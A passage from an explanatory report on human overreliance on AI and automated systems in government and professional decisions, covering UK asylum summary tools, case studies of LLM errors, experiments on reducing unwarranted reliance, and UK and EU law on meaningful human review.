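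Both figures are also hard to compare with the pilot's 9%. Missing information was enough to exclude a summary in the pilot, whereas in the later checks, according to Illingworth, an omission alone cannot make a summary fail. The later test was more lenient in this respect, so the tool may have deteriorated by more than the difference in percentages. But the marking form remains unpublished, and the tests may have differed in other ways.

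Open Rights Group says the experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated in those months. The denominator is an estimated 70,000 cases processed, not a count of summaries. Illingworth reports that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If only half the cases had a summary, the share checked would be 0.6%.

Checking a small percentage of summaries can be enough to estimate the error rate, but it misses most of the individual mistakes. A random sample of 203 gives an estimate accurate to within about six percentage points, whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The next table uses a hypothetical case in which the tool produces 10,000 summaries and experts check 30 of them at random.

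| Share of summaries with a flaw | Flawed summaries | Flawed summaries the experts would see | Flawed summaries they would not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, as in the pilot | 900 | About 3 | About 897 |
| 15% | 1,500 | About 4 or 5 | About 1,495 |
| 22% | 2,200 | About 7 | About 2,193 |

Everything in the last column depends on the caseworker. Some flaws would be trivial, such as a wrong date that is irrelevant to the claim, and careful caseworkers would notice others. The number that would change a decision is unknown.

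Open Rights Group's findings also include "no quality assurance" for the summaries. Because the same list mentions the expert checks, this presumably means that nobody routinely checks a summary before a caseworker uses it. Norris told MPs in April that expert testing of the policy tool was continuing, but Electronic Immigration Network reports that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that it had stopped.

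The group also questions the promised efficiency. Since April 2026, the monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. These figures make it harder to cite faster decisions as evidence that the tool works, but they don't prove that it caused the slowdown, because staffing, caseloads and policy can all change within a year.

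#### The office around the tools

John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined asylum casework in the second half of 2025, before the interview tool's launch. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes working conditions in which almost every theory of overreliance would predict problems. In a survey of 252 decision-makers, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. The department had raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. Staff typically left after about 11 months, and 44% of those surveyed had received no mentoring.

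Errors were common without LLM summaries. In the Home Office's quality sampling for the year to October 2025, reviewers rated 54% of decisions as satisfactory and 6% as both unsatisfactory and probably wrong. A fair test of the tool would therefore compare its mistakes with those of caseworkers who skim a transcript or rely on memory.

Some caseworkers are also well placed to catch an error. Nearly three quarters said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews a claimant also decides the claim. A caseworker who heard the claimant describe two arrests may notice that the summary mentions only one. A colleague who takes over the file has only the transcript to check the summary against, and may have a target to meet that day.

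When the inspector asked about AI, 38% of respondents said they had used the policy tool and 15% said they had used tools other than the two official ones. Of the 138 who gave a view on whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 52% agreed that they were and 15% disagreed. The inspector did not ask how respondents thought the tools produced their answers.

Tuckett also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents. The report does not give their number or state whether any claimant lost a case as a result. The incidents are separate from the use of the approved tools, which Open Rights Group also calls "ChatGPT" in its title because they use a model from the same family.

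#### What claimants can see

The Home Office told Parliament that it does not give asylum claimants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. Illingworth writes that claimants can ask for corrections to their interview record but may not see the summary. If a summary gives the year a man left his country as 2019 when he said 2016, he cannot point out the mistake unless the same date appears in his refusal letter.

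Open Rights Group's published findings include no claimant whose application failed because of a false summary. This is weak evidence of safety, since people who do not know a summary exists are unlikely to complain about one. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that the Home Office, responding to press coverage in October 2026, said that trained specialists make asylum decisions and that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results.

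### A child protection report

In September 2024 the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria published an investigation into a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT when drafting a report for a court. The court was deciding where a young child should live. The child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child.

In the most alarming passage, the report presented a doll as a sign of the parents' strengths, because they had given their child age-appropriate toys. The case file said that the father had allegedly used the doll for sexual purposes. An LLM asked to turn a list of facts into a professional report can easily produce a sentence like this, since the toys in most reports about families are ordinary toys. Anyone who compared the draft with the worker's own records could have caught the mistake.

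The commissioner concluded that the report understated the risk to the child, although its flaws did not change the outcome of the case. The worker had also given sensitive personal information to OpenAI. A department review found signs of possible ChatGPT use in about 100 of the cases the worker's unit had handled over a year, but these signs do not prove that the work contained errors.

The worker said they used ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional. The department had provided no specific guidance on generative AI. The worker may also have thought the text was more reliable than it was, but even someone who knew exactly how an LLM works would have sent the court the same sentence about the doll if they had submitted the draft without rereading it.

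### Asking ChatGPT who wrote an essay

There is much better evidence of a misunderstanding in a case at Texas A&M University–Commerce. In May 2023, an instructor there told his students that he had pasted each of their final assignments into ChatGPT twice and asked each time whether ChatGPT had written it. He gave an assignment no marks if the answer was yes both times. The university withheld some students' diplomas while it investigated.

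ChatGPT had no record of its past essays, so its "yes" was only generated text. After the message became public, someone gave ChatGPT a passage from the instructor's doctoral work, written before ChatGPT's release, and it replied that it could have produced that too.

Repeating the question did not help. Suppose ChatGPT answers "yes" for 80% of essays, whoever wrote them, and its two replies are independent. It will then answer "yes" twice for 64% of essays by honest students and 64% of essays by cheats. Two positive answers are equally likely for both groups, so they are worthless as evidence. This is still true if the two replies tend to agree, because the percentage rises equally for both groups.

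The instructor's message shows two of the beliefs that might lead people to defer to a chatbot: that it consults a record when it says what it wrote, and that getting the same answer twice confirms it. He might not have accused anyone if he had known how the chatbot worked. Students had to defend themselves with evidence such as the editing history of their documents. The university said that nobody failed the class or missed graduation over the accusations. It cleared several students, while at least one admitted having used ChatGPT in the course.

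### Which mistakes came from misunderstanding?

Investigators usually establish what an official did, and less often what she believed about the software. The table separates the two.

| Case | Evidence of a wrong idea of the machine | Other documented causes |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Courts accepted its totals, but the Post Office knew of doubts | Withheld evidence; defendants could not inspect the data |
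| Robodebt | Little, as officials knew that it used averages | Pressure for savings; unheeded legal advice |
| Facial recognition arrests | Uncertain, as police call a match a lead | Cheap checks left undone; line-ups that favoured a lookalike |
| Asylum tools | None, as nobody has asked caseworkers | Output targets, poor training, claimants not told |
| Victorian court report | Uncertain | Saving time; no specific guidance |
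| Texas essays | Clear, in the instructor's own message | Students had to disprove the claim |

The clearest misunderstanding did some of the least lasting damage, and the worst harm came from institutions that had reason to know better. The table may understate the role of misunderstanding, because it can include only what somebody thought to ask about. For example, a detective's paperwork would look the same whether the detective believed that a top-ranked face was almost certainly the right one or was just in a hurry.

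One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have happened if the decision-maker had understood the machine perfectly and nothing else had changed. The Texas accusations would probably not have happened. Robodebt would have gone ahead, and the Post Office's prosecutions very likely would have too. The arrests are harder to judge. A detective who knew that a large database almost always contains a lookalike might have asked for phone records, unless he had too much work or his superiors discouraged it.

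Officials sometimes doubt a computer record but cannot correct it. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border-control database with a system called Helios. Staff could previously get errors corrected in real time, but under Helios only the owner of the original data could correct them, and staff had no dedicated way to report mistakes. According to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, published by the ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, staff sent 87 requests in ten days to a team that no longer had the power to act on them. Inaccurate records led officers to detain people wrongly for extra checks. After the department set up a temporary reporting system, staff raised more than 6,500 incidents, and the department removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

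Those 87 requests came from people who had noticed errors, so trust in the computer output does not fully explain the wrong detentions. Unlike an LLM, a database has a particular entry to correct, but that does not help a traveller if nobody at the desk can correct it.

Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a score for allocating liver transplants that favoured older patients. Sarah Meredith, a young woman, discovered that changing any detail except her age would not have got her an offer of a transplant. Carlo said that no human oversaw the score and that patients could not appeal. Better-informed doctors could have explained the result to Meredith, but they could not have changed it without the authority to override the score.

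### Ten failures out of how many?

These cases are known because something went wrong and somebody found out. They can show that a detective may treat a ranked candidate as a culprit, or a teacher may treat a generated "yes" as a log entry, but not how often either happens. If one police force makes ten wrongful arrests in 1,000 searches and another makes ten in a million, newspapers can report ten stories about each, although the first force's error rate is a thousand times higher.

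Large totals don't show how common mistakes are unless the mistakes are counted. Carlo estimated that British police had scanned about 3 million faces with live facial recognition by October 2025, and that fewer than one scan in a thousand had led to a positive identification and an arrest. That implies fewer than about 3,000 arrests, but we can't tell from these figures how many were mistakes. She presented them as evidence of mass surveillance, and the number of scans is the relevant figure for that argument.

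The known cases also overrepresent people who had evidence of their innocence. Trevis Williams had a phone record and Angela Lipps had bank statements. An innocent man who was alone at home with his phone switched off might have pleaded guilty, and his case would then be counted as a success for the software. Newspapers also seldom report cases in which an official read the file and corrected the error. The known failures therefore leave out both hidden harm and successful checking, and nobody can tell from the stories which omission is larger.

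The expert checks on asylum summaries come closer to measuring how often the tool was wrong, provided that the Home Office chose the 203 summaries without looking for bad ones. They don't measure how often caseworkers believed it. To estimate overreliance, the department could check which of the failed summaries caseworkers had already used, whether they had noticed the flaw, and whether the false statement ended up in the decision.

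## Trials of ways to reduce unwarranted reliance

If the Home Office found that its caseworkers had believed many faulty AI summaries, it could discourage them from using the tool at all. They would then accept fewer wrong summaries, but they would also lose the good ones. A useful trial therefore counts how often people accept right outputs as well as wrong ones.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

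A common proposal is to show people the AI's reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice as they judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

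In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. What participants stood to gain also affected how much they relied on the AI.

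This fits the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer skipped a £30 check that was worth only £8 to her. If a page number in the summary for the £900 payment cut the cost of the check to £2, she would do the check. A paragraph on why the payment looked like a loan would only give her more to read. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research with a similar pattern, in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept correct ones and less likely to accept incorrect ones. However, reviewers can't use a page number to find what a summary has left out.

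### Deciding before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept advice. A simulated AI helped 199 people choose which ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it.

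Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. An office that chose software by staff satisfaction might therefore reject the most effective design. Even if the office adopted it, the staff who most needed help might benefit least.

Deciding first also takes time. A caseworker who had to write her own summary before seeing the LLM's would lose the 23 minutes that the tool saved in the Home Office pilot. She could instead note the few facts the claim depends on, then compare them with the LLM's summary.

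In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), participants solved reasoning problems with a chatbot that gave them direct answers, instructions or both. Those who got direct answers relied on the chatbot more, and this early reliance hurt their performance on later problems when it made mistakes. Direct answers are quicker while the chatbot is right, so a short trial with few errors could make them look like the better design.

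*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested telling people about values that the AI might have, a remedy meant not to interrupt their work. According to the title, this reduced their reliance on the AI. But writing rarely has one right answer, so lower reliance does not show that people rejected the bad suggestions and kept the good ones.

### Uncertainty in words and colours

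A chatbot's answers could also include a warning when they might be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine built on an LLM. When an answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This doesn't show that first-person wording works better, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not even when they differ only slightly.

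Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person expressions of uncertainty but warns that such wording can backfire and needs testing with a product's users. An expression of doubt is most useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If the housing office's LLM opened every summary with "I'm not sure", the phrase would not help the officer decide which files to open.

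Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other remedies. They recruited 400 people online to answer difficult law-school admission questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the admission questions was right half the time. One group saw plain advice. The second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, the third saw uncertain words highlighted in colour, and the fourth saw an argument or calculation that left out the answer.

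The colours came from the probability the model gave each word it wrote. Words with a probability below about 61% were pink, and those below about 37% were red. In the earlier example of the £900 payment, the model gave "loan" a probability of 64% and "gift" 20%. If the money was a gift, the false summary would show "loan" with no colour, while the true one would show "gift" in red. A low probability can also mean that several words would have done equally well. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had chosen the colours.

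### Losing good advice as well as bad

The table gives the results for the admission questions. It covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from GPT-4o's advice, because when the two matched, keeping the same answer would not show reliance.

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Error rate above which the remedy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | |
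| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | Any |
| With uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 44% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and assumes that rejecting right advice does as much harm as accepting wrong advice. Colouring cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so it would reduce mistakes overall only if more than 14/(14 + 18), or 44%, of the advice in these disagreements was wrong. If accepting wrong advice did ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the thresholds would fall to about 7% for coloured words and 4% for unstated answers. A remedy that is useless for ordinary letters could therefore be worthwhile for asylum decisions. These thresholds are rough, because the falls in acceptance of right advice could have been due to chance.

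The reminder looks best and was the easiest remedy to add, but it produced the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of how well people told right advice from wrong, and that improvement did not recur on the jar task. Participants' final scores on the admission questions did not differ significantly between the groups either. Each person saw at most four pieces of advice. An officer who sees the same reminder on a thousand summaries may stop reading it, a risk that Bo and colleagues acknowledge.

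In the jar task, the advice left out the answer, so people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Relative to their time on the original question, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw it in full.

A stronger warning may do more harm than a mild reminder. Peters and Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary by TRR 318, the German research centre behind the work, reports that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. In Skitka's follow-up, a warning about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not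 errors of omission.

### Showing several answers

The officer who sees only one summary cannot tell that another run might have described the £900 differently. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages that an LLM had generated in reply to the same question. Some of the passages contradicted each other. These contradictions lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information. Understanding improved most among those who read two passages, so a third was not clearly worth the extra reading.

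This remedy shows readers that the output is probabilistic without teaching them probability. A reader who sees "loan" in one summary and "gift" in another can tell that at least one is wrong and check the bank statement. With the probabilities in the earlier example, two summaries would disagree about the payment 53% of the time, and three would contain some disagreement 73% of the time.

However, showing two summaries works only when the model's answers vary. Suppose the money was a gift, but the model writes "loan" 98% of the time and "gift" otherwise. Two summaries would then disagree in only about 4% of cases. In the rest, they would agree, almost always on the wrong word, and the officer might feel surer than if she had seen only one. As with rerunning a summary, agreement doesn't prove the summaries are right, because every run uses the same weights and the same file.

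An office could reduce this danger by showing staff only the disagreements, without marking the other statements as confirmed. Lee and colleagues measured comprehension and opinions of the AI, so their experiment does not show whether officials would make better decisions about claimants.

### Teaching people how an LLM works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether teaching people how ChatGPT works makes them less likely to rely on its wrong answers. The trial took place in October 2024 with 36 Estonian school students. Nineteen read a text that explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, described its limitations, showed examples of hallucinations and gave tips on using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then worked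 on eight maths puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Lesson on how ChatGPT works | 63.2% | 48.7% |

The fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, while the fall in right answers accepted was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these figures mean the lesson would reduce mistakes only if ChatGPT was wrong on more than 71% of the puzzles. Students in the two groups rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the correct answer only 22 of those times, which is not much better than guessing.

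The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which may have left more careful students in the lesson group. The students who read the lesson said they knew more about how ChatGPT works, but nobody tested whether they did.

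Other short texts have worked better, at least with simulated AI systems. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin where a warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. People could use that warning to judge when to be careful, whereas a lesson on next-token prediction applies equally to every chatbot answer.

#### Machines, tools and companions

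*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2024 study in which 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched either one of three videos, each about five minutes long, or no video. The first video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools and described which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions.

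The companion video made people more likely to believe that LLMs have mental capacities such as having intentions. The machine video did not change these beliefs, but its viewers felt more positive about LLMs than people who had watched no video, and more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected decisions. A new sample of 604 people answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply generated with GPT-4o. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. The machine video made no clear difference overall. People who had seen it agreed with 75.1% of the replies, and those who had seen no video agreed with 75.8%.

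The machine video did affect how people treated contradictions. Across all groups, people agreed with about 85% of consistent replies and 62% of contradictory ones. Among those who had seen the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%.

Noticing contradictions could not improve anyone's score in this experiment, because contradictory replies were right exactly as often as consistent ones. Someone who accepted every consistent reply and rejected every contradictory one would get four of the eight questions right, the same as someone who accepted them all. Contradictions are probably a better sign of error in ordinary use, so the video might help there.

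The two experiments also show why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In the first, trust was highest after the tool video and lowest after the companion video. In the second, agreement with the replies was lowest after the tool video (74.4%) and highest after the companion video (76.6%). The differences in agreement are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the videos that raised trust also raised reliance.

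#### Looking inside a model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that lets people without technical training experiment on a real LLM. The user types a phrase such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the tool runs it through Llama-3.1-70B. A grid shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each stage of processing. The user can then drag one cell from a run about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum run, which changes the model's next word from "Rome" to "Paris".

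The tutorial also includes the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is". The model continues the sentence although nobody has told it a colour, which shows that it has only the prompt and its weights to work from. Trying this gives users direct evidence that a chatbot does not always consult a record.

In the trial, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established tool that teaches how LLMs are built. Both groups then took a 13-question quiz. One question was about how a chatbot decides what to write, and a wrong option was that it returns exact answers from stored training data. PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.7. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 against 3.30 out of five). Both differences could be due to chance.

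Nobody took the quiz beforehand, and every group used a tool, so the trial cannot show how much people learned from either one. PatchLens did get people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote prompts from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Lincroft and colleagues did not measure trust in LLMs or ask people to decide whether to accept an answer.

#### Knowledge, trust and decisions

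In another trial, reported in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed data from 592 Australian adults without a university education. Some saw a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. Both raised knowledge of ChatGPT, lowered trust in it and made people less inclined to ask it about riskier health problems. Neither changed people's intentions for low-risk questions, so the materials seem to have done more than make people generally wary. The trial did not measure decisions, which may differ from intentions.

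| Lesson | Knowledge | Trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on how ChatGPT works (Puppart and Aru) | Students felt better informed, but took no test | Not measured | Fewer right answers accepted; no clear change for wrong ones |
| Machine video (Chen and colleagues) | Not tested | No clear difference from no video | No overall change; fewer contradictory replies accepted |
| PatchLens (Lincroft and colleagues) | Inconclusive against another tool | Not measured | Not measured |
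| Animation or images (Ayre and colleagues) | Higher | Lower | Intentions only |

No trial in the table measured both people's decisions and their belief that chatbots retrieve stored answers. The trials therefore do not show whether a lesson that corrects this belief makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer training is more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop. Lincroft and colleagues report that it made students better at rewording their questions and at judging whether an LLM's replies were correct. But Qazi and colleagues found in 2025 that even doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed less accurately when an LLM's advice contained errors.

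It may also be more useful to teach people how often a system fails, and on what. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends correcting misconceptions about LLMs. It also suggests plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users. A housing officer could act on "the summary gets payments from relatives wrong in one file in ten" without knowing how the model works.

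### Practice with mistakes

People can also learn about a system's errors by encountering them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who did not, but their checks were still incomplete.

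In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback and money together led people to accept fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones, an improvement that most of these remedies did not produce. Paying for accuracy helped only a little in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film details.

Officials rarely get immediate feedback, but an office could provide it by planting errors. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and tell the screener straight away whether she caught them. A housing office could put a false statement into one summary in 50, tell the officer after she reviewed it, and correct the summary before it affected the claim.

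Planted errors would also give reviewers a stronger incentive to check. Suppose the LLM makes one serious error in every 500 files, and a reviewer who cares only about her own losses can find 80% of errors by checking, which takes effort she values at £30 per file. Checking would be worthwhile for her only if she lost at least £18,750 for each error she missed. If errors were planted in a further 2% of files, and missing one carried the same penalty as missing a real error, that threshold would fall to about £1,700.

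The office would also learn what share of the planted errors its staff accepted, which directly measures overreliance. It would need to record how many correct summaries they rejected too, because staff looking for planted errors may start to see errors that aren't there. The measure would be misleading if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. Describing a gift as a loan would be a better test than misspelling a name, because staff would have to check the bank statement to catch it.

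## Laws that depend on a human reviewer

When an officer misses most of the planted errors, the problem may be legal as well as practical. European and British data-protection law gives people extra protection when a computer makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. If the housing officer approves every refusal the software suggests, the software has in effect made the decisions, even though her name is on them. The law therefore needs a test of how much she must do before a decision counts as hers.

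### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or otherwise affect the person significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

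The word "solely" looks easy to get around, since an organisation could pay somebody to click "approve". A German case tested a related gap. SCHUFA, a credit reference agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant, identified as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

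In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's view and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would have to explain to the applicant a score it did not understand, while SCHUFA, which did understand it, would not have to explain anything. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

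By the same reasoning, the contractor that supplies the housing office's fraud score might be making decisions about claimants if officers nearly always stop payments to those who score above the threshold. But the judgment doesn't settle how much officers must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". The CJEU relied on the German court's account that a low score almost always led to a refusal, but that rate of agreement doesn't show how far the score itself changed lenders' decisions.

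The ruling fits an LLM's summary less well. Leaving one fact out of a summary can change the outcome of a case, but the ruling was about a probability, and a summary contains none for anyone to draw on.

Courts can also examine whether a human reviewer played a meaningful part in a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

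### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, then loosened this part of it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D for decisions made from 5 February 2026. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

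Article 22A now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as quoted in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. The same test applies to police forces under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the amended Data Protection Act, but there a legal effect counts only if it is adverse.

| How the office refused the claim | EU | UK |
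|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies | Usually allowed, but the claimant can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene |
| An officer signed without considering it | Same as software alone | Same as software alone |
| An officer weighed the output and the evidence | Outside these rules | Outside these rules |

The UK keeps tighter limits on fully automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

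The rule in the middle row is the hardest to enforce, because an office that adds a token reviewer will probably classify its decisions as human and never offer the safeguards. Its claimants would then be worse off than if the office had admitted that the software decides. They could complain that the review was a sham only if they suspected it.

A right of challenge helps only those who use it. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them challenge the refusal, and reviewers correct 60% of those cases. That corrects 60 refusals. A reviewer who checked every refusal before it was issued and caught only 20% of the errors would have corrected 200. The reviewer of a challenge has one advantage, because the claimant can tell her where to look.

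The ICO has long held that human involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. In *Human review*, it names automation bias and a lack of interpretability as causes of review that is not meaningful, and expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision. A reviewer can have all four and still have too many cases to examine each one properly. In March, the ICO began consulting on fuller guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published alongside that work in May, refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

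### Judgment that officials may not give away

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for councils, notes that public bodies must also follow administrative law when they automate. Two of that law's rules are much older than AI. An official with discretion must not *fetter* it by applying a policy too rigidly to allow any exception, and must not hand the decision to anyone the law has not authorised to make it.

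In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a government department refused a grant for gas cylinders because it did not pay for items costing less than £25 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, but said the department had to be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The housing office could likewise adopt a rule of investigating claims with a fraud score above 0.50. But an officer who refused to hear why a claimant had moved house three times would be fettering her discretion.

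*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is closer to automation bias. The housing minister turned down a company that wanted to dig gravel on farmland, under a policy of refusing unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. The housing minister could lawfully take advice, but not treat it as final. An officer who always adopts a computer's recommendation seems to be acting much as the housing minister did.

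These rules can cover cases that data-protection law misses. An officer who reads every page of a file is surely meaningfully involved, but might still treat one score as conclusive. Zerilli et al. warn in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that automation bias can have legal consequences for the department as well as for the people it harms.

A court can accept a decision made by a computer if Parliament has authorised it. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions on the minister's behalf, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. Without such a provision, it is less clear whether software can make decisions in place of an official. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal let civil servants decide in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for them. It remains an open question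 whether that reasoning extends to a program that nobody in the department can explain.

All this depends on a claimant bringing a case. Winning may not change the outcome, because the usual remedy is an order for the office to decide again properly, and it may lawfully reach the same decision.

### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk uses include many decisions about jobs, credit, public benefits, policing and asylum.

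Awareness is a modest goal, since a warning about automation bias only partly helped Skitka's students. A provider could meet the awareness part of Article 14 with a notice on the screen, although other parts require more. The organisation using the system must separately choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The organisation's duty may matter more, because a provider cannot control an office's caseload.

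When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometrics, at least two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The wrongful arrests showed that a second look at the same photographs is a weak check, so the rule would work better if one of the two people had to examine other evidence. Lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the rule where they consider it disproportionate.

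None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed above, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for these uses as 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

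Some systems may never fall under Article 14, because the Act lets a provider treat a system as lower risk if it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment and does not profile anyone. A provider might argue that summarising an interview is preparatory. But a caseworker who relies on a summary has only an account of what the claimant said, with no score to question.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the Act also required AI providers and organisations using AI to take measures so that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments encourage such measures instead of the Act requiring them. The final Omnibus addresses Article 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*, so training guides from before July 2026 may describe the duty wrongly.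 The original wording let employers decide what the training covered. A lesson on next-word prediction might have satisfied it, although the one Puppart and Aru tested did not clearly reduce overreliance.

### "The computer was working properly"

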